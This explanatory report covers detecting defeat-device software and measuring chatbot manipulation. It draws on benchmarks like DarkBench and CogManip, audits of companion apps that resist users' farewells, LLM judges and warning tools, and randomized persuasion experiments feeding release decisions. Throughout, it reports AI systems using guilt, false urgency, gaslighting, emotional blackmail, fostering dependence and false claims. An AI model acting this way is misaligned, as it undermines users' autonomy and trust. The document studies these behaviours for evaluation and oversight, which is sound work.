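The Nissan figures are measurements, but the Audi figures are predictions, and the researchers left checking them on the real cars to later work. The older Audi failed by only 8 mg/km, so a 5% overestimate of the second drive's emissions would be enough to turn a pass into a fail. The newer Audi's result is more secure, because 100 separate searches found nothing worse than 11 mg/km. If a real drive contradicts a prediction, the tester can add the new data and search again.

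ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) describes a more practical, seven-step procedure that regulators and other outsiders can use to find suspicious changes in emission controls by testing vehicles. It illustrates the steps with two Mercedes-Benz C-Class cars.

### Who should set the thresholds?

Changing a threshold can reverse a verdict. The Nissan would have failed both tests if the allowed difference had been 20 mg/km, and passed both if it had been 410 mg/km.

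D'Argenio and colleagues treat the thresholds, the distance measures and the standard inputs as parts of a contract about how the software should behave. In the 2019 paper, Biewer and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could publish thresholds for each model, or even advertise them, so that buyers could compare cars. Legal authorities could also set them in environmental regulations. Manufacturers have a reason to choose loose thresholds, and the people who breathe the exhaust usually aren't their customers, so it seems better for a regulator to set them.

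If nobody has set thresholds, a tester can choose generous ones, so that a violation is hard to explain away. The Nissan's allowance of 180 mg/km was more than twice the laboratory limit.

A badly chosen contract can also be impossible to satisfy. Suppose it includes two standard drives whose speeds are always 20 km/h apart, and the car emits 50 mg/km on one and 300 mg/km on the other. If the contract allows emissions to differ by at most 100 mg/km between drives within 15 km/h of each other, a drive halfway between the two must emit no more than 150 mg/km to match the first and at least 200 mg/km to match the second. No software can do both, so a fail would reveal a fault in the contract rather than the car.

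### What can a pass or a fail prove?

A tester who had stopped after the Nissan's first modified drive would have reported a pass. Nobody can try every possible drive within 15 km/h of the official one. The Nissan tests also deliberately varied only the speed, so they give little information about how the car responds to other changes, such as colder weather.

Biewer and colleagues show that robustly clean software always passes their tests, but doped software may also pass every possible test if it can respond to the same input in more than one way. For such software, the definition of robust cleanness requires every possible result on either drive to have a close counterpart among the possible results on the other. A tester sees only one result per drive and can't rule out that the software could have produced a different one.

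A fail is stronger evidence, because one drive is enough to show that the software broke the contract if the measurements are sound. But it doesn't show why, and the cause could be a bug or a legitimate way of protecting the engine. The researchers wrote the contract that the Nissan broke, so the fail doesn't show that the car broke the law.

In defeat-device cases, courts have to consider exemptions as well as emissions. In July 2026, the High Court in London rejected most of the claims that Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan had used unlawful defeat devices. About 1.6 million people brought the litigation, and the trial examined 20 sample cars. The court did find limited breaches, and possible compensation is still under review, according to Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial*. The claimants' lawyers intend to seek permission to appeal,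 according to Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026).

### Helping people oversee automated decisions

The 2023 paper by Biewer and colleagues also applies the idea to systems that judge people. In its example, an imaginary university scores PhD applicants using their grades, a test result and the ranking of their previous university. An employee called Unica rejects anyone below a cut-off unless she finds something wrong with the score. She can't check every case thoroughly by hand, so the researchers designed a monitor to help her.

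The monitor takes a real applicant as the standard input and searches for invented applicants who are similar but get very different scores. It replaces the two fixed thresholds with a function, f, that allows larger differences in score as applicants become less alike:

d_out(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(d_in(i, i′))

Suppose an applicant scores 48, just below a cut-off of 50. The monitor finds that an otherwise identical applicant from a university three places higher in the ranking would score 63. If f allows a difference of 5 points for such a small change, the 15-point gap is a violation, and the monitor alerts Unica while she can still act on it.

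This resembles the paired test for feeds that Cen and Shah proposed, but it starts from a real person's case and leaves the decision to a human. Biewer and colleagues insist that a human decide because there may be a good reason for treating two similar applicants differently. The monitor also can't detect unfairness already in the data, such as grades that understate an applicant's ability.

Measuring the distance between two people is much harder than measuring the distance between two speeds. Someone has to decide how many places in a university ranking equal one grade point, which is partly a judgement about fairness. Anyone who applied the definition to a chatbot would similarly have to decide how close an ordinary conversation is to a test. Overseers may still need such comparisons, because pre-release tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) indicate that several of the properties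 that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

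## How are manipulative tactics in chatbot conversations detected?

Manipulation has no unit of measurement, so researchers who test chatbots break it down into specific tactics and measure a chatbot's propensity to manipulate by counting the replies that contain those tactics.

### From a concept to a list of cues

El-Sayed and colleagues turned their definition of manipulation into something close to a checklist. They reviewed the literature, held workshops with academics and sorted the ways a chatbot can persuade into six mechanisms. For each mechanism, they listed features to look for in a conversation. They also ranked the mechanisms by risk of process harm.

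| Mechanism | Some of its features | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human, fake expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Guilt, fearmongering, gaslighting, threats | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism | A human name, simulated feelings | Intermediate |
| Trust and rapport | Flattery, claims of shared interests | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Decoy options, cherry-picked facts | Intermediate |
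| Personalisation | Remembering the user, adapting to their views | Lower |

Gaslighting means trying to destabilise someone's sense of reality. Readers are more likely to agree on whether a message does this than on whether it "bypasses reason". But the list also includes politeness, which builds rapport, and the word "I", which makes software seem human. A detector that flagged everything on the list would flag almost every courteous reply.

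Akbulut and colleagues consulted outside experts and narrowed the list to eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, othering and maligning (turning people against another group), making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

Suppose a woman tells a fitness app's chatbot that she wants to cancel her subscription. This invented example summarises its five replies and labels them with those cues:

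| Reply | What the chatbot tells her | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She used the app twice this month, and it costs £10 | None |
| 2 | Nearly everyone who takes their health seriously stays subscribed | Social conformity pressure |
| 3 | Her price is available only until midnight (it has no end date) | False urgency |
| 4 | She never mentioned cancelling and must be confused (she did mention it) | Doubt in her own perception |
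| 5 | Her leaving would be cruel after all it has done for her | Appeal to guilt |

Someone could label replies 2 and 5 from the words alone. They would need to read the earlier conversation to label reply 4, and to know the app's prices to label reply 3, because a real deadline would be useful information. Akbulut and colleagues measure overall propensity as the share of replies with at least one cue, which here is four out of five, or 80%. This measure gives the mild pressure in reply 2 the same weight as the attempt in reply 4 to make her doubt her memory.

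### Building and checking an LLM judge

Reading thousands of conversations by hand is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge. They give the judge a definition of each cue, sometimes with a few labelled examples, and ask whether a reply contains that cue. They then compare the judge's answers with human labels. A false positive is an honest reply that the judge flags, and a false negative is a manipulative reply that it misses.

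Akbulut and colleagues checked their judge on 499 replies from 271 conversations, which were labelled by crowdworkers (5,401 labels), experts and their own team. They had validated the judge only for public policy, so they didn't use it on their conversations about health and finance. It flagged at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was instructed to use such cues, and in 8.8% when the chatbot had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive.

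The human labels need checking too. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) used a script to tell GPT-4o when to include dark patterns in a conversation. Dark patterns are designs that deceive or pressure users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. Two of the researchers then labelled 150 replies without seeing the script, which called for a dark pattern in 51 of them. One found a dark pattern in 45 of those 51 and in 2 of the other 99, agreeing with the script on 142 replies (94.7%).

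Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Two people who labelled replies at random, but used each label as often as the script and the researcher did, would agree 56% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.947 − 0.560) ÷ (1 − 0.560) = 0.88

The two researchers agreed with each other less often, on 90.7% of replies, for a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If trained people disagree on about one reply in eleven, some of a judge's apparent errors will be differences of opinion.

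### Why rare manipulation causes so many false alarms

Suppose a judge catches 90% of manipulative replies and wrongly flags only 2% of honest ones. Its usefulness depends on how common manipulation is among the 100,000 replies it reads:

| Manipulative replies | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27,000 | 1,400 | 95% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |
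| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |

The first row resembles an experiment in which researchers tell a chatbot to manipulate people. Ordinary use may be closer to the last row. Sharma and colleagues searched Claude conversations and found that each type of severe case was at least as rare as in that row, although they were looking for distorted beliefs and actions, not individual cues.

In the last row, the judge flags about 2.1% of replies, roughly 20 times the true rate. An auditor can correct for this:

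true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (share of manipulative replies caught − false-positive rate)

This gives (0.02088 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.001, or 0.1%, which is correct. But if the auditor had estimated the false-positive rate at 1.9% instead of 2%, the result would have been 0.21%, more than double the true rate. With 500 honest replies to test the judge on, the standard error of the false-positive estimate is about 0.6 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.1 points would take nearly 20,000 honest replies. When manipulation is rare, a judge is therefore more useful for choosing which conversations a person should read than for estimating how often a chatbot manipulates people.

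### DarkBench

A benchmark can reduce this problem by using prompts that invite manipulation, so that manipulative replies are no longer rare. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *DarkBench* by writing example prompts for six categories of dark pattern, using language models to generate more, and reviewing the results. They put the final 660 prompts to 14 models and recorded one reply per prompt from each model. Three LLM judges (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) labelled the replies.

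| Category | What the judges looked for | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship with the user | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Implying that the chatbot is a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
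| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

The overall average was 48%, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Models from the same company tended to have similar rates, which suggests that developers' choices matter. All of these models are now old.

Kran and colleagues designed the prompts to elicit dark patterns, so the 48% doesn't estimate how often people encounter them. The categories also include behaviour that is harmful but doesn't necessarily manipulate the user, such as writing misinformation on request. The judges may not have been neutral, since Gemini rated brand bias in its own family of models more leniently than the other two judges did. The researchers also couldn't systematically test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots, which could include a goal of keeping users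 talking.

### What single replies miss

DarkBench tests one prompt and one reply at a time, so it would miss a reply like number 4 in the fitness example, which is manipulative only because of what the woman had written earlier.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 1,000 four-turn scenarios. GPT-4o played a user with a set personality and particular weaknesses, seeking help with, for example, a purchase or a career decision. A version of GPT-4o also acted as judge. It read the chatbot's replies and private reasoning, then scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, for a maximum total of 150.

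Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points, while the other nine models scored lower. Stronger models generally scored higher, but GPT-5.4 was an exception, so more capable models aren't necessarily more manipulative.

Vague answers and attempts to reframe the user's problem were more common early in the conversations. Invented facts and false claims of authority appeared mostly in the middle, while emotional blackmail and attempts to encourage dependence came mainly towards the end, so a single-turn test would tend to miss the emotional tactics. In 13,000 conversations, the judge found no case of a chatbot flatly denying facts, so a test for only the crudest tactics could also make these models look safe.

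Yue and colleagues then changed the hidden instructions given to two of the models. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to pursue goals such as prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent, its score for encouraging dependence rose by 0.70 points and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36. When they told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, these scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. Neither instruction made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted GPT-5.4. An audit of a model without hidden instructions may therefore reveal little about a product that adds its own.

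The instruction to be objective also raised DeepSeek's scores for several strategies, including obfuscation, which casts some doubt on the judge. Yue and colleagues suggest that the increase may reflect cautious wording rather than clearly harmful manipulation. If so, the judge probably counted some hedging as manipulation. Simulated users may also inflate the results, since Akbulut and colleagues found higher cue rates in conversations with simulated participants than in those with real ones.

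### When the user says goodbye

An auditor can also look for manipulation at the moment a company has the most to gain from it. For a companion app that earns money from engagement, that may be when the user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and more often in longer conversations.

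They then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of them labelled the replies by hand. They found emotional manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4%. They found no manipulation in replies from the sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish.

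The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the companion claimed to need the user, pressed for an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, described physically holding the user back, or ignored the farewell.

To test whether the first five tactics worked, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each participant received one of six replies at random and could then leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

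| Reply to the farewell | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes holding the user back | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

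All five tactics kept people talking longer. The most effective tactic, in which the companion mentioned that it had one more thing to say, worked by making people curious. Some of the other tactics worked partly by making people angry enough to argue. Enjoyment didn't explain any of the increases. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in about three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave.

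The most effective tactic made people no more likely to want to quit than the neutral reply did. Companies and regulators that rely on complaints would therefore tend to hear about clingy or threatening companions and miss the tactic that keeps people in the conversation longest.

This is good evidence that a farewell reply can delay someone's departure. But the delay was little more than a minute, a much smaller effect than the dependence that might develop over weeks. The audit also doesn't show that the companies intended these tactics. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, for example, so a possessive reply could come from a character's description or from the underlying model's training. It's also debatable whether the mildest tactic is manipulative, since a friend might ask, "You're leaving already?"

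Some pressure comes from the app around the conversation, such as a notification that prompts the user to return, and a judge that reads only messages can't detect it. The 5Rights Foundation, a UK-based children's rights organisation, examined the design of nine products, including the game Monopoly Go!, TikTok, ChatGPT and Google Gemini. Murphy (2026) reports in *Social media's 'harmful' designs to hook children also found in online games* that the foundation found online games and AI apps also use designs that social media companies use to hook children. A review like this can identify risky features, but it can't measure how strongly they affect children.

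### Does a warning help people resist?

Most of these methods produce a report after the conversation ends, but AI Watchdog, a prototype from researchers mainly at the MIT Media Lab, warns people during it. After each turn, it sends the user's message and the chatbot's reply to a separate language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, along with definitions of five of DarkBench's six categories (all except user retention). If the model detects a dark pattern, a cartoon dog beside the chat barks, names the suspected category and asks the user to think again. AI Watchdog doesn't change the chatbot's reply.

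Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested it on 150 Americans, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and to research a presentation about social media. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies followed instructions to use a dark pattern, and each of these ten led to a choice. In one case, the chatbot described one hotel warmly and another in a single plain sentence, although the first was more expensive and had worse reviews.

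The researchers divided participants into five groups of 30 and recorded how often they followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions. They also gave everyone a button for flagging messages that seemed manipulative.

| Group | Followed the suggestion | Flagged the dark pattern |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing on dark patterns beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
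| Warning that the user could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissable warning made a statistically significant difference to people's choices. Half of the people who had no help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw this warning. The researchers had expected the warning that required a written reply to work best, but found no clear benefit from the extra effort of writing one.

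The warnings didn't work by making people better at spotting manipulation themselves. Four in five participants never flagged a manipulative reply, and the differences in flagging between groups weren't statistically significant. People who saw the dog bark as a warning may have felt no need to flag the message as well.

Noticing manipulation didn't seem to protect people much either. Participants who were better at recognising misinformation flagged more dark patterns but followed the chatbot's suggestions about as often as everyone else. People flagged the chatbot's claims to have human feelings or memories more than any other dark pattern, at 14%, but followed the accompanying suggestion 73% of the time. With only 30 people per group, the experiment could have been too small to detect a modest benefit from the briefings.

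The choices also had no real consequences, since nobody had to pay for the hotel. The main result counts only choices that followed a scripted dark pattern, so it can't show whether the warnings put people off good advice too.

The detector raised many false alarms. It had agreed with the script on 92% of replies when the researchers selected it, but only about 80% during the experiment. On average, it caught 8.7 of the 10 scripted dark patterns and flagged 4.4 of the other 18 replies. A few of those flags may have been justified, but the researchers who labelled a sample by hand each found dark patterns in only 2% of the replies that weren't supposed to contain them.

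About two-thirds of the detector's alarms flagged replies that were scripted to be manipulative, in a conversation where more than a third of the replies were. If only 1% of replies were manipulative and the error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 29 would be correct, and people would probably learn to ignore them.

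## How is the effect of a manipulative chatbot on people measured?

Researchers measure a chatbot's effect by randomly assigning some people to talk to it and others to do something else, then comparing what the groups believe and do. This can show whether people changed their minds, which counting manipulative cues cannot. Most of these experiments have studied persuasion in general. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one that studied manipulation specifically, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro model.

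### Facial recognition, funds and sleeping tablets

The researchers ran nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. There were 3,590 participants in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. Each participant marked an initial view on a scale from 0 to 100, then learned more about the topic in one of three ways, chosen at random:

- With "explicit steering", they talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal, such as turning them against a policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative cues.
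- With "non-explicit steering", they talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive them or make things up.
- In the control group, they turned over cards with short written arguments and didn't use a chatbot.

Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then marked their view again and had two chances to act on it, one involving money.

In the policy studies, participants considered a question such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public places. They could then sign a petition and donate some of a £3 bonus (or a similar sum in dollars or rupees) to a campaign group. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to speak to an adviser and invest a £1 bonus in the mix of funds they had chosen.

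In the health studies, participants chose between two supplements with different drawbacks. For example, one sleeping tablet worked within 20 minutes but left 30% of users groggy the next morning, while the other took at least an hour and had few side effects. Participants could ask to speak to a health adviser, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were all invented, and participants were debriefed after each study.

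The researchers counted a belief as flipped if the hidden goal went against the person's initial view and the person crossed the midpoint of the scale. They counted a belief as strengthened if the goal matched the initial view and the person moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who started at 60 had to reach 80. These yes-or-no measures miss some large changes, such as a fall from 95 to 55, even though a fall from 52 to 48 would count as a flip.

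### Reading an odds ratio

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who had it divided by the share who didn't. Suppose 30% of the control group and 45% of the chatbot group change their minds:

control odds = 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43

chatbot odds = 0.45 ÷ 0.55 = 0.82

odds ratio = 0.82 ÷ 0.43 = 1.9

A ratio of 1 means the two groups changed their minds equally often, and a ratio below 1 means the chatbot changed fewer minds than the cards did. With a ratio of 1.9, people in the chatbot group were 1.5 times as likely to change their minds (45% compared with 30%), not 1.9 times as likely.

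The table gives the share of participants with each outcome, with the odds ratio relative to the control group in brackets. A dagger marks a statistically significant difference from the control group.

| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% (1.39†) | 56% (1.46†) |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% (1.83†) | 49% (2.10†) |
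| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% (1.25†) | 40% (1.34†) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% (3.53†) | 49% (4.76†) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% (3.05†) | 65% (3.44†) |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38†) | 62% (1.52†) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% (0.73†) | 59% (1.04) |
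| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42†) |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

The effects on beliefs were strongest in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details more than the cards did. If so, some of the effect came from the ordinary benefits of having something explained, although the chatbot's aim was to promote one fund.

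People who had talked to a chatbot were also more likely to invest their bonus. They invested it in the mix of funds they had chosen, which wasn't necessarily the one the chatbot had recommended, so the increase may partly reflect greater confidence in their own choice.

The health results look weak, and the chatbot without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. This may be partly because the health cards were reviews from people who had tried the supplements. Of the participants who read them, 58% strengthened their preference, compared with 17% in finance. Explicit steering strengthened beliefs in 59% of cases in health and 49% in finance, so its success rate was higher in health, but its odds ratio relative to the cards was much lower. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable than the others, perhaps because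 its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

Outcomes also differed by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. In the policy and health studies, people in India were more likely to make a commitment or spend money, but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. These comparisons pooled everyone in each country, including people who had only seen cards, so they don't isolate the chatbot's effect. They are still good evidence that people in different countries respond differently to such tasks, although the policies and funds also varied by country.

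### Why cue counts can't replace tests on people

In the policy conversations, the explicitly steered chatbot used manipulative cues in more than three times as many replies as the other chatbot (30.3% against 8.8%), but it was not significantly more effective on any of the four policy outcomes. Across all three subjects, it was significantly more effective on 3 of the 12 outcomes (both belief measures in health, and strengthened beliefs in finance), and the two chatbots did not differ significantly on the other nine. Without cue counts for health and finance, it is unclear whether the gap in cues was larger there.

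In the policy studies, 49% of people flipped their belief under explicit steering and 46% without it. Given the number of participants, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 10, so the results do not rule out an effect of the cues. However, a developer who had seen only the cue counts might have wrongly expected explicit steering to be far more effective.

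Conversations in which the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the participant moving in the direction it pushed. Those in which it maligned another group, or cast doubt on sources such as the news media, were more likely to end with a change of belief. These correlations may not show the cues' effects, because the chatbot might use guilt mainly when someone is already resisting. The researchers also didn't adjust for the number of correlations they tested, so a few may be due to chance.

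A low cue count is also weak evidence that a chatbot has little influence on people. The chatbot without manipulative instructions did significantly better than the cards on six of the eight policy and finance outcomes, although more than nine in ten of its policy replies contained none of the eight cues. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it captures the effect of good arguments as well as manipulative ones. Comparing the two chatbots comes closer to isolating the effect of manipulation, but doesn't fully isolate it because both used some cues.

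Developers therefore need both measures, since a test of efficacy alone would miss process harm.

### What makes political chatbots persuasive?

Manipulative cues appear to explain little of a chatbot's success. The largest study of what explains the rest is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

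The researchers gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Asking for facts and evidence moved opinion most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some psychological techniques, such as fitting an argument to the listener's moral values, were less persuasive than the plain instruction. Each extra factual claim a model made was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

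Giving the models personal information, such as the person's initial view and reasons for it, increased their effect by only 0.4 points on average, although many people worry that chatbots will exploit what they know about a user. The way a developer finishes training a model mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, which is about the gain the researchers predicted from training a model with 100 times more computing power.

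The researchers made a small model more persuasive by training a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, then using it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o.

More persuasive settings also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling another model to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. But they still misinformed people, and none of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted covers ordinary factual errors, so a chatbot could mislead many people and have a cue count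 close to zero.

Later work suggests that telling a chatbot to use facts doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that this instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less so. In their first experiment, GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 points to 12.7. They also compared the models with real campaign advertising. On immigration, an advert raised support for a policy by 13.5 points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. The advert lasted a minute at most, while a typical conversation included over 600 words from the chatbot, so the comparison can help a campaign choose between the two but doesn't show that a chatbot's arguments are better.

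### Newer models against professional persuaders

A comparison between AI and human persuaders is fairer when both can hold a conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 with several groups of people. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped to choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

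The debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When the AI had to wait about 90 seconds and keep its replies to around 55 words, as the debaters did, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than they did.

Participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. An auditor therefore can't rely on asking users whether a chatbot deceived them.

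In another experiment in the same study, participants could give any amount of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers who had worked for a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions was gone when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A survey taken straight after a conversation can therefore greatly overstate how much someone's views change in the long run.

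How much a chatbot changes people's opinions may be a poor guide to what they will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask nearly 15,000 people in the UK to sign real petitions, which required a name and email address. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the combinations of model and instructions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that won the most signatures. Instructing the model to give facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. All eight strategies, including those that used emotion or the prospect of regret, raised signing by between 16 and 24 points.

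One explanation is that the conversations changed some people's opinions and other people's behaviour. Opinions moved mainly among those who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. This is plausible, but the first experiment compared only 15 combinations, which is too few to rule out a substantial correlation. An observed correlation of 0.05 is then compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. It still seems unwise to test a chatbot on beliefs alone. Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and behaviour, and found that both chatbots flipped many more policy beliefs than the cards did but didn't significantly increase donations.

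### From experiment to release decision

Google DeepMind uses experiments like these to help decide whether a model is safe to release. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels", meaning abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and so add to the severe harm that the company would expect in a world without generative AI. The use of cards as a control fits this baseline. The company introduced the level in September 2025, as Axios reported in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), and still describes it as exploratory.

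Before releasing a new frontier model, the company runs early tests and compares the results with an alert threshold, which is meant to warn the company before a model reaches the critical level. If a model crosses the threshold, internal and external experts assess how close it is to the critical level, and the company draws up a response, usually extra safeguards. The company can also change the threshold if it judges the model is still far from the critical level. A model that reaches the critical level needs internal approval and a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before public release.

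Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an early version of the experiment, which the company ran on 610 people in the UK. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help a simulated user reach a decision. The company gave more weight to efficacy, because the critical level concerns what someone could achieve by misusing the model. It concluded that the model was not near the alert threshold and released it.

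That conclusion is hard for an outsider to check. The report's section on manipulation doesn't state what odds ratio would trigger an alert, and with 610 people the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the two models. Several such differences between successive models could add up to a large one. Testing every model against the same cards, rather than only against the previous model, would help to reveal this.

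The critical level also leaves out most of the behaviour that users are likely to meet. It covers large-scale harm from people misusing a model, so a companion app that pleads with someone not to log off would fall well below it. In April 2026 the company added lower levels for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover some other areas, including chemical and biological weapons, but not manipulation.

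Not every new model gets its own experiment. Google DeepMind's (2026) model card for its Gemini 3.5 audio models refers to frontier-safety evaluations of two related models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash. This saves a lot of work, but Akbulut and colleagues tested only text, and a voice may persuade people differently.

Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have mentioned manipulation or related ideas in public documents about their models, but that standards for measuring it are at an early stage. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a risk report from Shanghai AI Lab, measures how far people's opinions moved in conversations on nine controversial topics and how often the model succeeded. More capable models were generally more persuasive, while weaker ones sometimes hardened people's original views. Google DeepMind, by contrast, found that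 Gemini 3 Pro was no more effective than its predecessor, though the Shanghai report compared a wider range of models.

### Would the results hold outside an experiment?

Some features of these experiments probably make chatbots look more powerful than they are. Few people have firm opinions about a supplement they have just heard of, so their preferences are easy to change. Someone choosing a real pension would have more to lose than a £1 bonus, and could consult a friend or look up the fund. In the policy studies, Akbulut and colleagues told participants not to leave the browser window, to keep them from discovering that the campaign groups didn't exist.

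Participants were also mostly crowd workers, who are paid to take part in online studies and so have a reason to keep reading. A typical conversation in the contest with the debaters lasted 14 minutes, and many people would quit long before that if they weren't being paid.

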